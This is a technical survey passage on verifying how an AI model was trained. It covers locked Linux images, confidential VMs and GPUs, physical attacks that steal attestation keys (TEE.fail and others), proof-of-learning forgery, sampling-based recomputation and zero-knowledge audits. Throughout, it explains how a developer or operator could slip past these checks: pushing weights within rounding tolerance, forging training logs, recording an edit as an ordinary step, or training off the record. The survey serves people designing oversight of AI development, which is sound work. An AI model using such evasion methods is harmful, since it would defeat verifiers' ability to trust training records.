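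The Linux feature dm-verity protects the files. It splits a read-only file system into 4,096-byte blocks and builds a Merkle tree of their hashes, with a single root hash. If the developer puts the root hash in a file that the start-up code measures, the boot measurements cover every program on the system disk. An operator who edited PyTorch on the disk would cause a read error, and one who built a new image would change the root hash and therefore a PCR.

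Kernel lockdown, which Linux has included since 2019, protects the kernel from root. In its basic mode, root cannot write to kernel memory, load a module without a valid signature, or use kexec to start an unsigned kernel. Lockdown also keeps root from directly opening the range of host addresses through which a GPU exposes its memory. Once switched on, lockdown stays on until the server reboots.

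Lockdown does not protect ordinary processes, including those of a training job. Root on a locked-down server can still pause a worker with a debugger and double its learning rate. A separate Linux setting prevents even root from attaching a debugger to any process until the next reboot. The kernel applies the same permission check to direct writes into another process's memory, so the setting also blocks those writes and Python's interface for running code from outside the process.

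| Setting | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No login | Ordinary administration after boot | Flaws in programs that accept outside input |
| Read-only verified files | Edits to programs and libraries on the system disk | Changes in memory, and code or settings on a writable disk |
| Signed modules only | Kernel modules without an approved signature | Any module from whoever holds the signing key |
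| Kernel lockdown | Changes to the kernel, and direct access to device memory | Changes to ordinary processes |
| Debugging disabled | Debuggers and direct writes to another process's memory | A different library or setting the next time the program starts |

A verifier needs evidence that all these settings are on. If they are in the kernel's start-up options or in the verified files, the boot measurements provide that evidence.

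Linux's run-time file log, IMA, can extend PCR 10 with the digests of files that programs open after boot. It misses later changes in memory, and its coverage depends on its policy. One built-in policy records every program and compiled library but records other files only when root reads them, so a Python script that runs under an ordinary account might leave no entry. In a locked image, IMA is most useful for the writable disks that dm-verity cannot cover.

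### Apple's Private Cloud Compute and AWS attestable images

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, answers AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices. According to Apple, the servers have no remote shell or interactive debugger, and staff cannot get privileged access even to fix an outage. Only logs and metrics of kinds Apple specified in advance can leave a server. Apple publishes the software images it uses in production and lists their measurements in an append-only public log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it.

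Publishing the images would help a verifier of training most, because outsiders could inspect the software before relying on a quote. But Private Cloud Compute runs finished models and discards a user's data after answering, so it never has to resume a six-week training job or change a setting partway through. Apple also designs the servers' chips and controls the keys behind their attestation. That protects users well against a rogue administrator, but a regulator who doubted Apple itself would still depend on Apple's hardware.

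Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced attestable images in 2025 for customers who rent its virtual machines. The build tools calculate reference measurements that cover the whole image, including the customer's applications. When the machine runs, its virtual TPM signs a document containing the boot measurements, and AWS's key service can withhold a decryption key unless they match the reference measurements. An attestable image can still allow administrator access, because AWS leaves it to customers to remove remote logins. To check that they have done so, a verifier has to examine the image or rebuild it from source. As with AICert, the verifier also has to trust the cloud provider, which supplies the TPM.

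A locked image is harder to use for training than for answering requests, because engineers often intervene in a long training run, for example to restore a checkpoint after the loss jumps or to lower the learning rate. A developer could allow this through a small control program that accepts a few specified commands and adds each one to the signed record. The verifier would have to review that program especially carefully, because a command that loads an arbitrary file would give the operator back most of root's power.

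### What a locked image cannot stop

A training image contains a kernel, a GPU driver, PyTorch and many smaller libraries, and a flaw in any of them might let an intruder, or the developer, run other code. GPUBreach obtained root through an error in NVIDIA's genuine driver, which a signature check would have accepted. Updating the software usually means building a new image and rebooting, so a developer might leave a known flaw in place until a 42-day run ends.

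The hypervisor is a bigger problem because the settings inside the image don't apply to the host. The host administrator still controls the virtual machine's memory and usually its virtual TPM. Running the image directly on the hardware removes the hypervisor, but a developer with its own data centre still has physical access to the servers.

### What confidential VMs and GPUs isolate

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main technologies for confidential VMs. The processor encrypts each VM's memory with a separate key that the host never receives. The hypervisor can still stop the VM or refuse to start it, but cannot read or usefully alter its memory.

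A GPU has to hold weights and data unencrypted while it calculates with them. NVIDIA protects them with a hardware firewall that, in confidential mode, blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory, for example 90% (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). Data travels between the confidential VM and the GPU through a shared buffer that the host can read, so the sender encrypts it first. NVIDIA does not encrypt the GPU memory because it considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and reach the memory.

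Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 for the 2026 revision of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so outsiders can't tell whether those 1,042 locations matter.

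The processor and the GPU each produce their own attestation, and software inside the VM connects them:

1. The processor measures the software that it loads into the confidential VM and signs a quote containing the measurement.
2. A checking program inside the VM asks the GPU for its certificates, which trace back to a key that NVIDIA fused into the chip, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
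3. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records covering components such as its firmware and settings.
4. The program compares these records with reference values from NVIDIA, and the VM can then allow the GPU to start work.
5. An outside verifier receives both the quote and the GPU report, or a verdict on the pair from a service such as NVIDIA's.

The GPU report identifies a genuine GPU and its firmware, but it does not cover the weights, the dataset or the training program. The verifier also relies on the VM's software to have requested the report from the GPU that will run the training, so the GPU evidence depends on the processor evidence.

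### Why root inside the protected machine keeps its power

Encryption prevents the host from reading the VM's memory, but the processor decrypts that memory for any program inside the VM that has permission to use it. Root inside a confidential VM can therefore attach a debugger, replace a library, substitute records or edit a checkpoint, just as it can on an ordinary server. Gu and colleagues note that the confidential VM also holds all the privileges needed to configure the GPU, so compromising the VM undermines the GPU's protection.

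Run B, in which the operator alters the training program on day 3, would have the same outcome in a confidential VM if the operator had a root login. The quote would describe the software as it was at launch. According to NVIDIA, attestation is typically a one-time event at startup. That is suitable for a company that wants to check a cloud server before sending it a decryption key, but it leaves the same six-week gap between check and use as measured boot.

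NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted, but a verifier of training also has to distrust the tenant inside the VM. The architecture runs workloads on a minimal operating system with few components to attack, which is part of what a verifier would want. But it doesn't protect against flaws in the application or cover network connections between applications.

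Combining a locked image with confidential hardware guards against both kinds of administrator. PAL\*M, which hashes training records as the program reads them, needs this combination to support its claims.

| Action | Locked image on an ordinary host | Confidential VM and GPU with a root login | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root alters a running worker | Blocked | Possible | Blocked |
| Host administrator alters the VM's memory | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
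| Someone edits a checkpoint on outside storage | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless the program checks the digest when it loads the file |
| Someone exploits a flaw in the training software | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Developer builds a dishonest training program into the image | Possible | Possible | Possible, but a reviewer could find it |

In the last row, the hardware would faithfully protect and attest to the dishonest program.

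### What the protection costs in training

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured training on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each job ran on the same machine with protection on and off. One model was dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them.

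| Training job | Time without protection | Time with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, bfloat16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit format (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

At these rates, a 42-day run would take about 47 days with the mixture of experts, 48 with the dense model in bfloat16, and 52 with FP8. Asad and Grunseid summarise the overhead as 10% to 13%, which excludes the FP8 result. They attribute that result to communication taking a larger share of a shorter step, but their times don't fit this explanation, because the FP8 job was slower than the bfloat16 job even without protection.

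They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's link for GPUs in the same system. Arithmetic on the GPU is almost unaffected. In a separate test with four GPUs, the speed of an all-reduce, the operation that workers use to combine gradients, fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of about 16%, though the paper gives 10%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures, so an independent test would be useful. NVIDIA's own published benchmarks cover only inference.

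Earlier estimates were far higher. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protection made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL. In the common ring method, where each GPU passes data to its neighbour, they calculated the number of encryption and decryption operations per training step as:

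```
4k(n − 1)
```

In this formula, n is the number of GPUs and k is the number of separate all-reduce operations in a step. GPT-2-XL used 142 per step, so four GPUs needed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. Sending gradients in larger groups reduced the slowdown to about three times. Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own GPU code because no driver for protected training on several GPUs was publicly available. The B200 has built-in NVLink encryption, and measurements on real hardware are better evidence of how much encryption slows training now.

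Eight GPUs was also the largest group NVIDIA listed for its B200 and B300 server systems in mid-2026. The first software for confidential H100s allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. A later mode allowed several but left their NVLink traffic unencrypted, so someone with physical access to the links might read or alter it.

A run with 512 workers would need 64 such servers, but nobody in these studies measured protected training across more than one server. Asad and Grunseid explain that training across servers is harder because confidential mode stops network cards from moving gradients directly into and out of GPU memory. The data has to pass through the CPU on both servers, and each GPU's encrypted connection to its CPU carries only about 10 GB per second.

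For a rough estimate of the time involved, suppose a model has seven billion weights and 14 GB of gradients, and the eight GPUs in each server divide the exchange between servers equally. In a ring of 64 servers, each GPU would send and receive about 3.4 GB each way per step. At 10 GB per second, each direction takes about 0.34 seconds, so the exchange takes about 7% of a five-second step if sending and receiving fully overlap, and up to 14% if they don't. Overlapping the transfers with computation would reduce this, while network delays would increase it.

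Trusted I/O, a newer design, would let approved devices access a confidential VM's memory directly, removing much of the need to send data through encrypted buffers. Linux 6.19 added initial support in February 2026. But according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver at the time still sent all data through the buffers.

A run on 64 servers needs a valid attestation from each one, and the servers must check one another before exchanging gradients. Otherwise an unprotected worker could join the job and influence every copy of the model. Confidential mode also makes the job harder to maintain because it disables NVIDIA's GPU code profilers, which could leak protected data.

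### What the analysis of NVIDIA's design found

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data moves between the confidential VM and the GPU. They examined these paths by modifying the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

| Path | Finding |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but the host can read and change information about their order |
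| Memory transfers through that processor | Timing may reveal how much data moves |
| Reports of memory errors | One counter visible to the host, with low risk |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | Some queue information and completion signals unprotected |
| Erasing of GPU memory | The host can read the commands and alter the completion signals |
| CUDA, which carries the training data, weights and GPU code | Unknown, because the software is closed |

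The first result is the most relevant to a provenance claim, because changes matter more than leaks. A malicious host might repeat, reorder or drop commands to the GPU, which the researchers say may partly undermine the integrity of a computation. They did not show that anyone could use this to alter a model, and the signatures on other commands would stop the host from inserting its own. They could not inspect CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, so they could only reason about how it ought to protect the data that matters most in training.

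They tested a single H100, so their results may not apply to newer GPUs. The protection also depends on the CPU. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of flaws in AMD's technology and four of flaws in Intel's, published between 2022 and 2026. Unmitigated Risk lists an AMD flaw from February 2025. Google found that a weak hash in AMD's signature check let someone load malicious microcode, the processor's lowest-level software. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, and a verifier should reject quotes from processors without those updates.

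### Physical attacks on attestation keys

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that steals the keys behind Intel's attestation. The attack uses a device that observes traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for similar equipment. The researchers obtained attestation keys from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

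With such a key, an attacker can sign a false quote on any computer, and the signature will verify. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says that the researchers' forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest rating. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's check while running workloads with no protection. They didn't need to break the GPU, because the quote they forged was the evidence that should have tied the GPU to the VM.

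Chuang and colleagues describe taking attestation keys from Intel machines, but on AMD they took a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential VM. Reports sometimes overstate the AMD result, as Unmitigated Risk does when it says the attack extracted attestation keys from both companies' technologies. The AMD result is still serious for training evidence, because a program that signs training records would also keep its key inside the confidential VM.

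Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before TEE.fail. Intel says in its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), that both were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with older DDR4 memory. WireTap recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX enclaves. Battering RAM broke SGX's memory protection, and on AMD machines it let an altered confidential VM pass attestation. The TEE.fail attack extended the threat to the newer servers on which developers would run confidential GPUs.

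All three attacks require physical access to the server. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. These conditions would stop most outsiders, but a cloud provider or a developer with its own data centre already meets both.

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of their products' protections. AMD plans no firmware update, according to the forum post, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in current processors with new microcode. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to encryption that always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled value. Manufacturers chose this encryption so that they could protect much more memory than earlier designs allowed, and Chuang and colleagues therefore expect the attacks to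 keep working for the foreseeable future.

Since the disclosure, some organisations that rely on these processors have begun checking where the processors are. One method confirms that a server is in a known cloud provider's building, and a stricter one accepts only listed processors whose owners are known to keep them secure. Blockchain projects were implementing both in 2026. A list would also help with training, because nobody could use a key stolen from one unlisted computer to attest for all 64 servers. But if the listed processors are in the developer's own data centre, the verifier must still either trust the developer not to open the servers or arrange for someone else to guard them.

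## Can a verifier check the training without trusting the host?

A verifier can repeat part of the training on its own computers and compare the results with the developer's record. It then matters much less who had root on the developer's servers, because an altered step gives a different result when the verifier recomputes it with the declared program and data. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so most proposals check a random sample:

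1. The developer declares the program, settings and random seed, and publishes a digest of the dataset.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and publishes their digests. It can't later produce different checkpoints that match.
3. Once the record is complete, the verifier chooses steps at random.
4. For each chosen step, the developer hands over the checkpoint before it, the checkpoint after it and the data used in between.
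5. The verifier compares these with the published digests, recomputes the step and compares its result with the second checkpoint.

A developer that knew in advance which steps would be checked could train honestly on those and do anything on the others. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest choosing the steps using a random value that doesn't exist until the developer has committed, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain. To save storage, their design reveals some of the choices after each pass through the data. They point out that once the last choice is public, the developer can fake the rest of the run without being caught.

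Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by having the verifier commit to a secret seed before training and reveal it only after the whole record is frozen. They also require the verifier to reject the run if the developer can't produce a chosen checkpoint. Otherwise the developer could claim to have lost any checkpoint that would reveal cheating.

### How many steps to check

If an operator alters m of T steps and the verifier checks k steps at random, the chance of catching at least one altered step is approximately:

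```
P(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/T)^k
```

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the verifier checks 1,000 of them, which takes about 1% of the original computation:

| Altered steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

Sampling is therefore very good at finding persistent changes. In Run B, the operator alters the program on day 3 of 42, which affects more than 90% of the steps. Three random checks would have a more than 99.9% chance of catching this.

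A single edit is much harder to find. Comparing digests across each restart would expose a checkpoint edited while the job was stopped. But the operator could record the edited weights as the result of an ordinary training step. The digests would then match, and the verifier would have a 1% chance of choosing that step.

Large runs are also harder to check, because recomputing one step of a 512-worker job takes as much computation as all 512 GPUs did for that step. A verifier with less hardware could recompute one random worker's gradient in each of the 1,000 steps, provided the developer had committed to every worker's gradient separately. If one worker was altered throughout the run, the chance of catching it would be 1 − (511/512)^1000, or about 86%.

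Storage is also a problem. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 GB. Keeping a copy for each of 100,000 steps would take 81 million GB. The developer could keep fewer checkpoints and rerun the training from the nearest one, but this works only if the rerun reproduces the committed values.

### Rounding differences and what they can hide

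Computers round the result of nearly every floating-point calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. In FP16, the 16-bit format described earlier, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore leaves 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip and the software. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same operation produces 0 on an NVIDIA L40S GPU and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100. Over a training run, such differences can accumulate and produce different weights.

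A verifier that demanded identical results would reject many honest developers. It therefore accepts a step if the recorded weights are close enough to its own. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition this way:

```
d(θ_next, g(θ, x)) ≤ ε
```

Here θ is the recorded weights before the step, x is the data, g is the training calculation, and θ_next is the recorded weights after it. The function d measures distance, and ε is the tolerance.

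An operator can also exploit the tolerance by pushing the weights in the same direction at every step, always just within the limit. Over 100,000 steps, this could move the weights by up to 100,000 times the tolerance if later training doesn't push them back. Ordinary rounding errors mostly point in different directions and partly cancel, so 100,000 of them, if independent, add up to only about 316 times the size of one.

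The distance also reduces billions of weights to a single number, so several different checkpoints may pass the same check, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) observes. Suppose rounding changes each of seven billion weights by about 0.0000004. The straight-line distance is then about 0.03, roughly the same as changing 1,000 weights by 0.001 each. A tolerance wide enough for the rounding would also admit this deliberate edit. Whether an edit that small could install a useful backdoor depends on the model, but a verifier could reduce the risk by also limiting the change to any single weight.

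### Proof-of-learning and its successors

Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that a company could prove it had trained a model that someone later stole. The developer keeps a log of checkpoints, data and settings, and a verifier can recompute any of the steps. The researchers tested the method on image classifiers. Ideally, faking a log would take at least about as much computation as training the model.

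Later attacks showed that it can take much less. For example, a thief who has the final weights but no training history can write a log whose checkpoints run in a straight line from random weights to the stolen ones. The thief makes each gap slightly smaller than the verifier's tolerance and declares a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier recomputes a step, the weights hardly move, so the result is within the tolerance of the next checkpoint and the step passes, even though the thief did no training.

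A verifier could reject such a strange learning rate, but choosing a sound tolerance is hard in general. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes setting it above the error of an honest recomputation and far below the distance between separate training runs. That still leaves a range of values an attacker can use.

Forged data matters more for provenance claims. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes replacing the records in a log with records from another dataset that produce almost the same updates. The model and checkpoints are then genuine, but the log lists the wrong data. Publishing the dataset's digest before training makes this harder, because the developer has to find the substitutes among records it has already declared. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed scaling proof-of-learning and making it resistant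 to attack as unsolved.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, which focuses on the data used to train a model. A model temporarily fits records unusually well just after training on them, so a verifier can test a checkpoint on the records the developer says it used recently. The developer also commits to a random seed, which restricts its choice of starting weights. In experiments with language models, these tests caught the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. However, good results on the declared records are only weak evidence that the model wasn't also trained on a small amount of other data.

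Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to remove the need for a tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. "Optimistic" means that a customer accepts the run unless an auditor who repeats it reports a mismatch. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the intermediate results and tells the auditor which way it rounded the borderline cases. The researchers reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, using an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Requiring an exact match exposes small edits that a tolerance could miss, but repeating the whole run takes about as much computation as the original training.

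SciCheck returns to sampling. Nguyen and colleagues divide a run into segments of 50 steps, recompute ten of them, and measure the error relative to how far the recomputed weights moved:

```
error = ‖w_recomputed − w_recorded‖ / ‖w_recomputed − w_start‖
```

This would defeat the near-zero learning rate, since the bottom of the fraction would be tiny and the error enormous. The researchers trained 1,620 small models for their main experiment, some honestly and some not. They caught every run in which someone had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the labels throughout. They also tested developers who skipped part of the training and filled in the record:

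| Share of the run never computed | Predicted chance of passing | Measured share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | none |

In one of the runs that passed, only 35 of the 50 steps in a chosen segment were genuine. The error was 0.58, within that model's tolerance of 0.65, which was high because its GPU calculations were hard to reproduce. Tolerances for the same type of model ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and a verifier using the higher end could miss a great deal.

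Recomputing the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the complete procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model. The largest model had about 500,000 weights. A single tampered segment had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being detected, and the researchers did not test attackers who design their logs to pass recomputation.

### A protected CPU that checks ordinary GPUs

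The verifier in these methods needs to see the training data, which may be confidential. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead put the verifier's program in a confidential VM on the server's CPU, and the GPU needs no protection of its own.

Their system is for training with differential privacy, which limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes a model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out. The researchers assume that the company controls the GPU and everything else outside the confidential VM. Each step works as follows:

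1. The GPU calculates the average of the shortened gradients and sends it to the confidential VM.
2. The VM secretly decides, with a 10% probability, whether to recompute that average from its own copy of the weights.
3. The VM adds the noise and updates its copy of the weights, then tells the GPU which noise it used so that the GPU can make the same update.

The VM holds the official weights, so an operator who edits the GPU's copy can affect the model only through the gradient the GPU sends back. The VM also rejects any gradient longer than the permitted maximum. If the VM checked 10% of gradients, it would have a 10% chance of catching a single forged gradient and a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50.

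Ge and colleagues assume an attacker will use the rounding tolerance, which could allow many small pushes in one direction. When a checked gradient differs slightly from the VM's result, the VM adds the difference to a running total and stops the job if the total grows too large. It recalculates larger differences at higher precision and accepts only a limited number of them. For GPT-2, this keeps the total hidden change over the run below 9.5 times the maximum gradient length, with at most a 5% chance that an attacker exceeds the limit without the VM stopping the job.

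The researchers fine-tuned small language models, the largest with roughly 350 million weights, on one GPU. Checking 10% of the steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time, while running everything inside the confidential VM would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. The CPU can be too slow to keep up as models grow, and at a 15% checking rate, the overhead for one of the larger models reached 30.2%.

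In their experiments, attackers who forged up to 50 gradients to make the model more accurate gained less than one percentage point on most tasks and about 2.3 on the remaining one. The researchers did not test backdoors, and a few unchecked steps might be more useful to an operator trying to plant one. The certificate also depends on the CPU's attestation, so the physical attacks described earlier would undermine it if the developer owns the server.

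### Zero-knowledge proofs for a frontier run

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation produced a stated result without revealing its private inputs. A developer could use one to answer an auditor's checks without handing over its data, weights or model design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose this for the largest models' pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

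One scheme assumes no trust in the developer or its servers, but relies on cryptography and on a device that the auditor attaches to the network between servers. Without the device, a developer could commit to a consistent record of a run that its cluster never performed. The device hashes the traffic, and the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every training step. The auditor then chooses a step, and the developer reruns it and proves that randomly selected values follow from the committed ones.

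This design checks the exact arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so the training has to be reproducible to the last bit. The researchers measured what that costs. Training a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s took 1.6% to 8.2% longer, depending on the length of the text sequences. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5% to 1.5%. They have not built the proof system, and they calculated its costs for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million:

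| Audit | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Proof of one complete step | $14,000 (7 hours on 1,024 GPUs) |
| Suggested mixture of 10,610 checks, of which ten cover a complete step | $326,000 |
| Proofs of 1,000 complete steps | $14 million |

The strongest guarantee and the smallest overhead come from different checking plans. Checking 1,000 steps would miss a developer that had altered 1% of the steps only about four times in 100,000, but proving all 1,000 in full would use 14% of the training budget. Checking ten complete steps would catch the same developer only about 10% of the time. The suggested mixture also includes checks that use less of the budget, but these help only if they cover an altered operation.

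Even a "complete" proof checks only a sample of the values within each step. It examines 4,605 entries from each large matrix calculation, which is almost certain to reveal a change to 1% of the calculation's entries. A change to 0.02% of the entries would go undetected about 40% of the time, and some of the backdoor edits described earlier altered 0.02% or less of the model's weights.

The researchers expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. According to their survey, VeriLoRA can prove one fine-tuning step of a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, but it replaces the GPU's floating-point arithmetic with simpler arithmetic. Nobody had yet proved a full language model's training step in the GPU's own arithmetic, and the researchers say they would have to redesign the protocol if they could not do this. The proposal does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement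 learning or runs spread over several data centres.

Exact checking is also harder at this scale because hardware occasionally produces a wrong number without reporting an error. The researchers estimate 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. Any one of them could make an honest developer fail a check, so a developer that did change the training could blame the mismatch on hardware.

### Training outside the committed record

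Recomputation tests whether the recorded steps follow from one another. It can't find training that nobody recorded:

| Operator's action | Would recomputing a sample of steps expose it? |
|---|---|
| Run an altered program for most of the training | Yes, after a few checks |
| Record a single edit as an ordinary step | Only if the verifier chooses that step |
| Push the weights slightly at every step, within the tolerance | No, unless the verifier adds up the differences |
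| Start from weights already trained on undeclared data | No |
| Train further after the last commitment | No, but the released model's digest would not match |
| Train a different model on other servers | No |
| Include harmful records in the declared dataset | No, because the verifier trains on them too |

A developer could train a model secretly for a month, declare the result as the starting weights and then train honestly from there, and every declared step would pass the check. Checking the starting weights against a declared seed, as described earlier, would rule this out. The first proof in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' scheme shows that training began from the committed weights, but not where those weights came from.

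The network device could detect extra steps on the servers it monitors, because there would be more traffic than the recorded steps account for. Large amounts of undeclared data within the recorded steps are also fairly easy to find. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, about half the steps use undeclared records, and seven random checks would have about a 99% chance of catching this. Neither method would detect training on another cluster.

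A verifier might therefore want to know whether the developer's other GPUs are really idle. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, test ways to estimate this without trusting the host or the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. In one puzzle, the GPU searches for a rare hash value, which occupies many of its processing units at once. In another it multiplies matrices, as AI models do, and in a third it performs a chain of calculations that must be done in order.

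The fourth puzzle tests memory. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks for a hash that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the host to make room for a model, the answer arrives late by about:

```
delay ≈ S/B
```

S is the amount of data and B is the speed of the connection to the host. For 60 GB at 50 GB per second, the delay would be about 1.2 seconds.

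The hash puzzle took longer on an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre card from 2018, when the card was also running a language model. A model using 9 GB of memory caused a longer delay than one using 2 GB. Both models were answering queries, not being trained. Running the puzzle constantly uses a lot of power and computing time. The memory test uses less because the verifier can run it at random moments.

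Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". A slow answer suggests that a GPU is busy but doesn't show what it is calculating, so the method is better for checking GPUs that are supposed to be idle than those running a declared job. The verifier also needs a complete list of the developer's GPUs. Rounding differences help the researchers identify which model of GPU answered, but don't distinguish two cards of the same model. A developer could train on one card and answer the puzzles with a spare of the same model.
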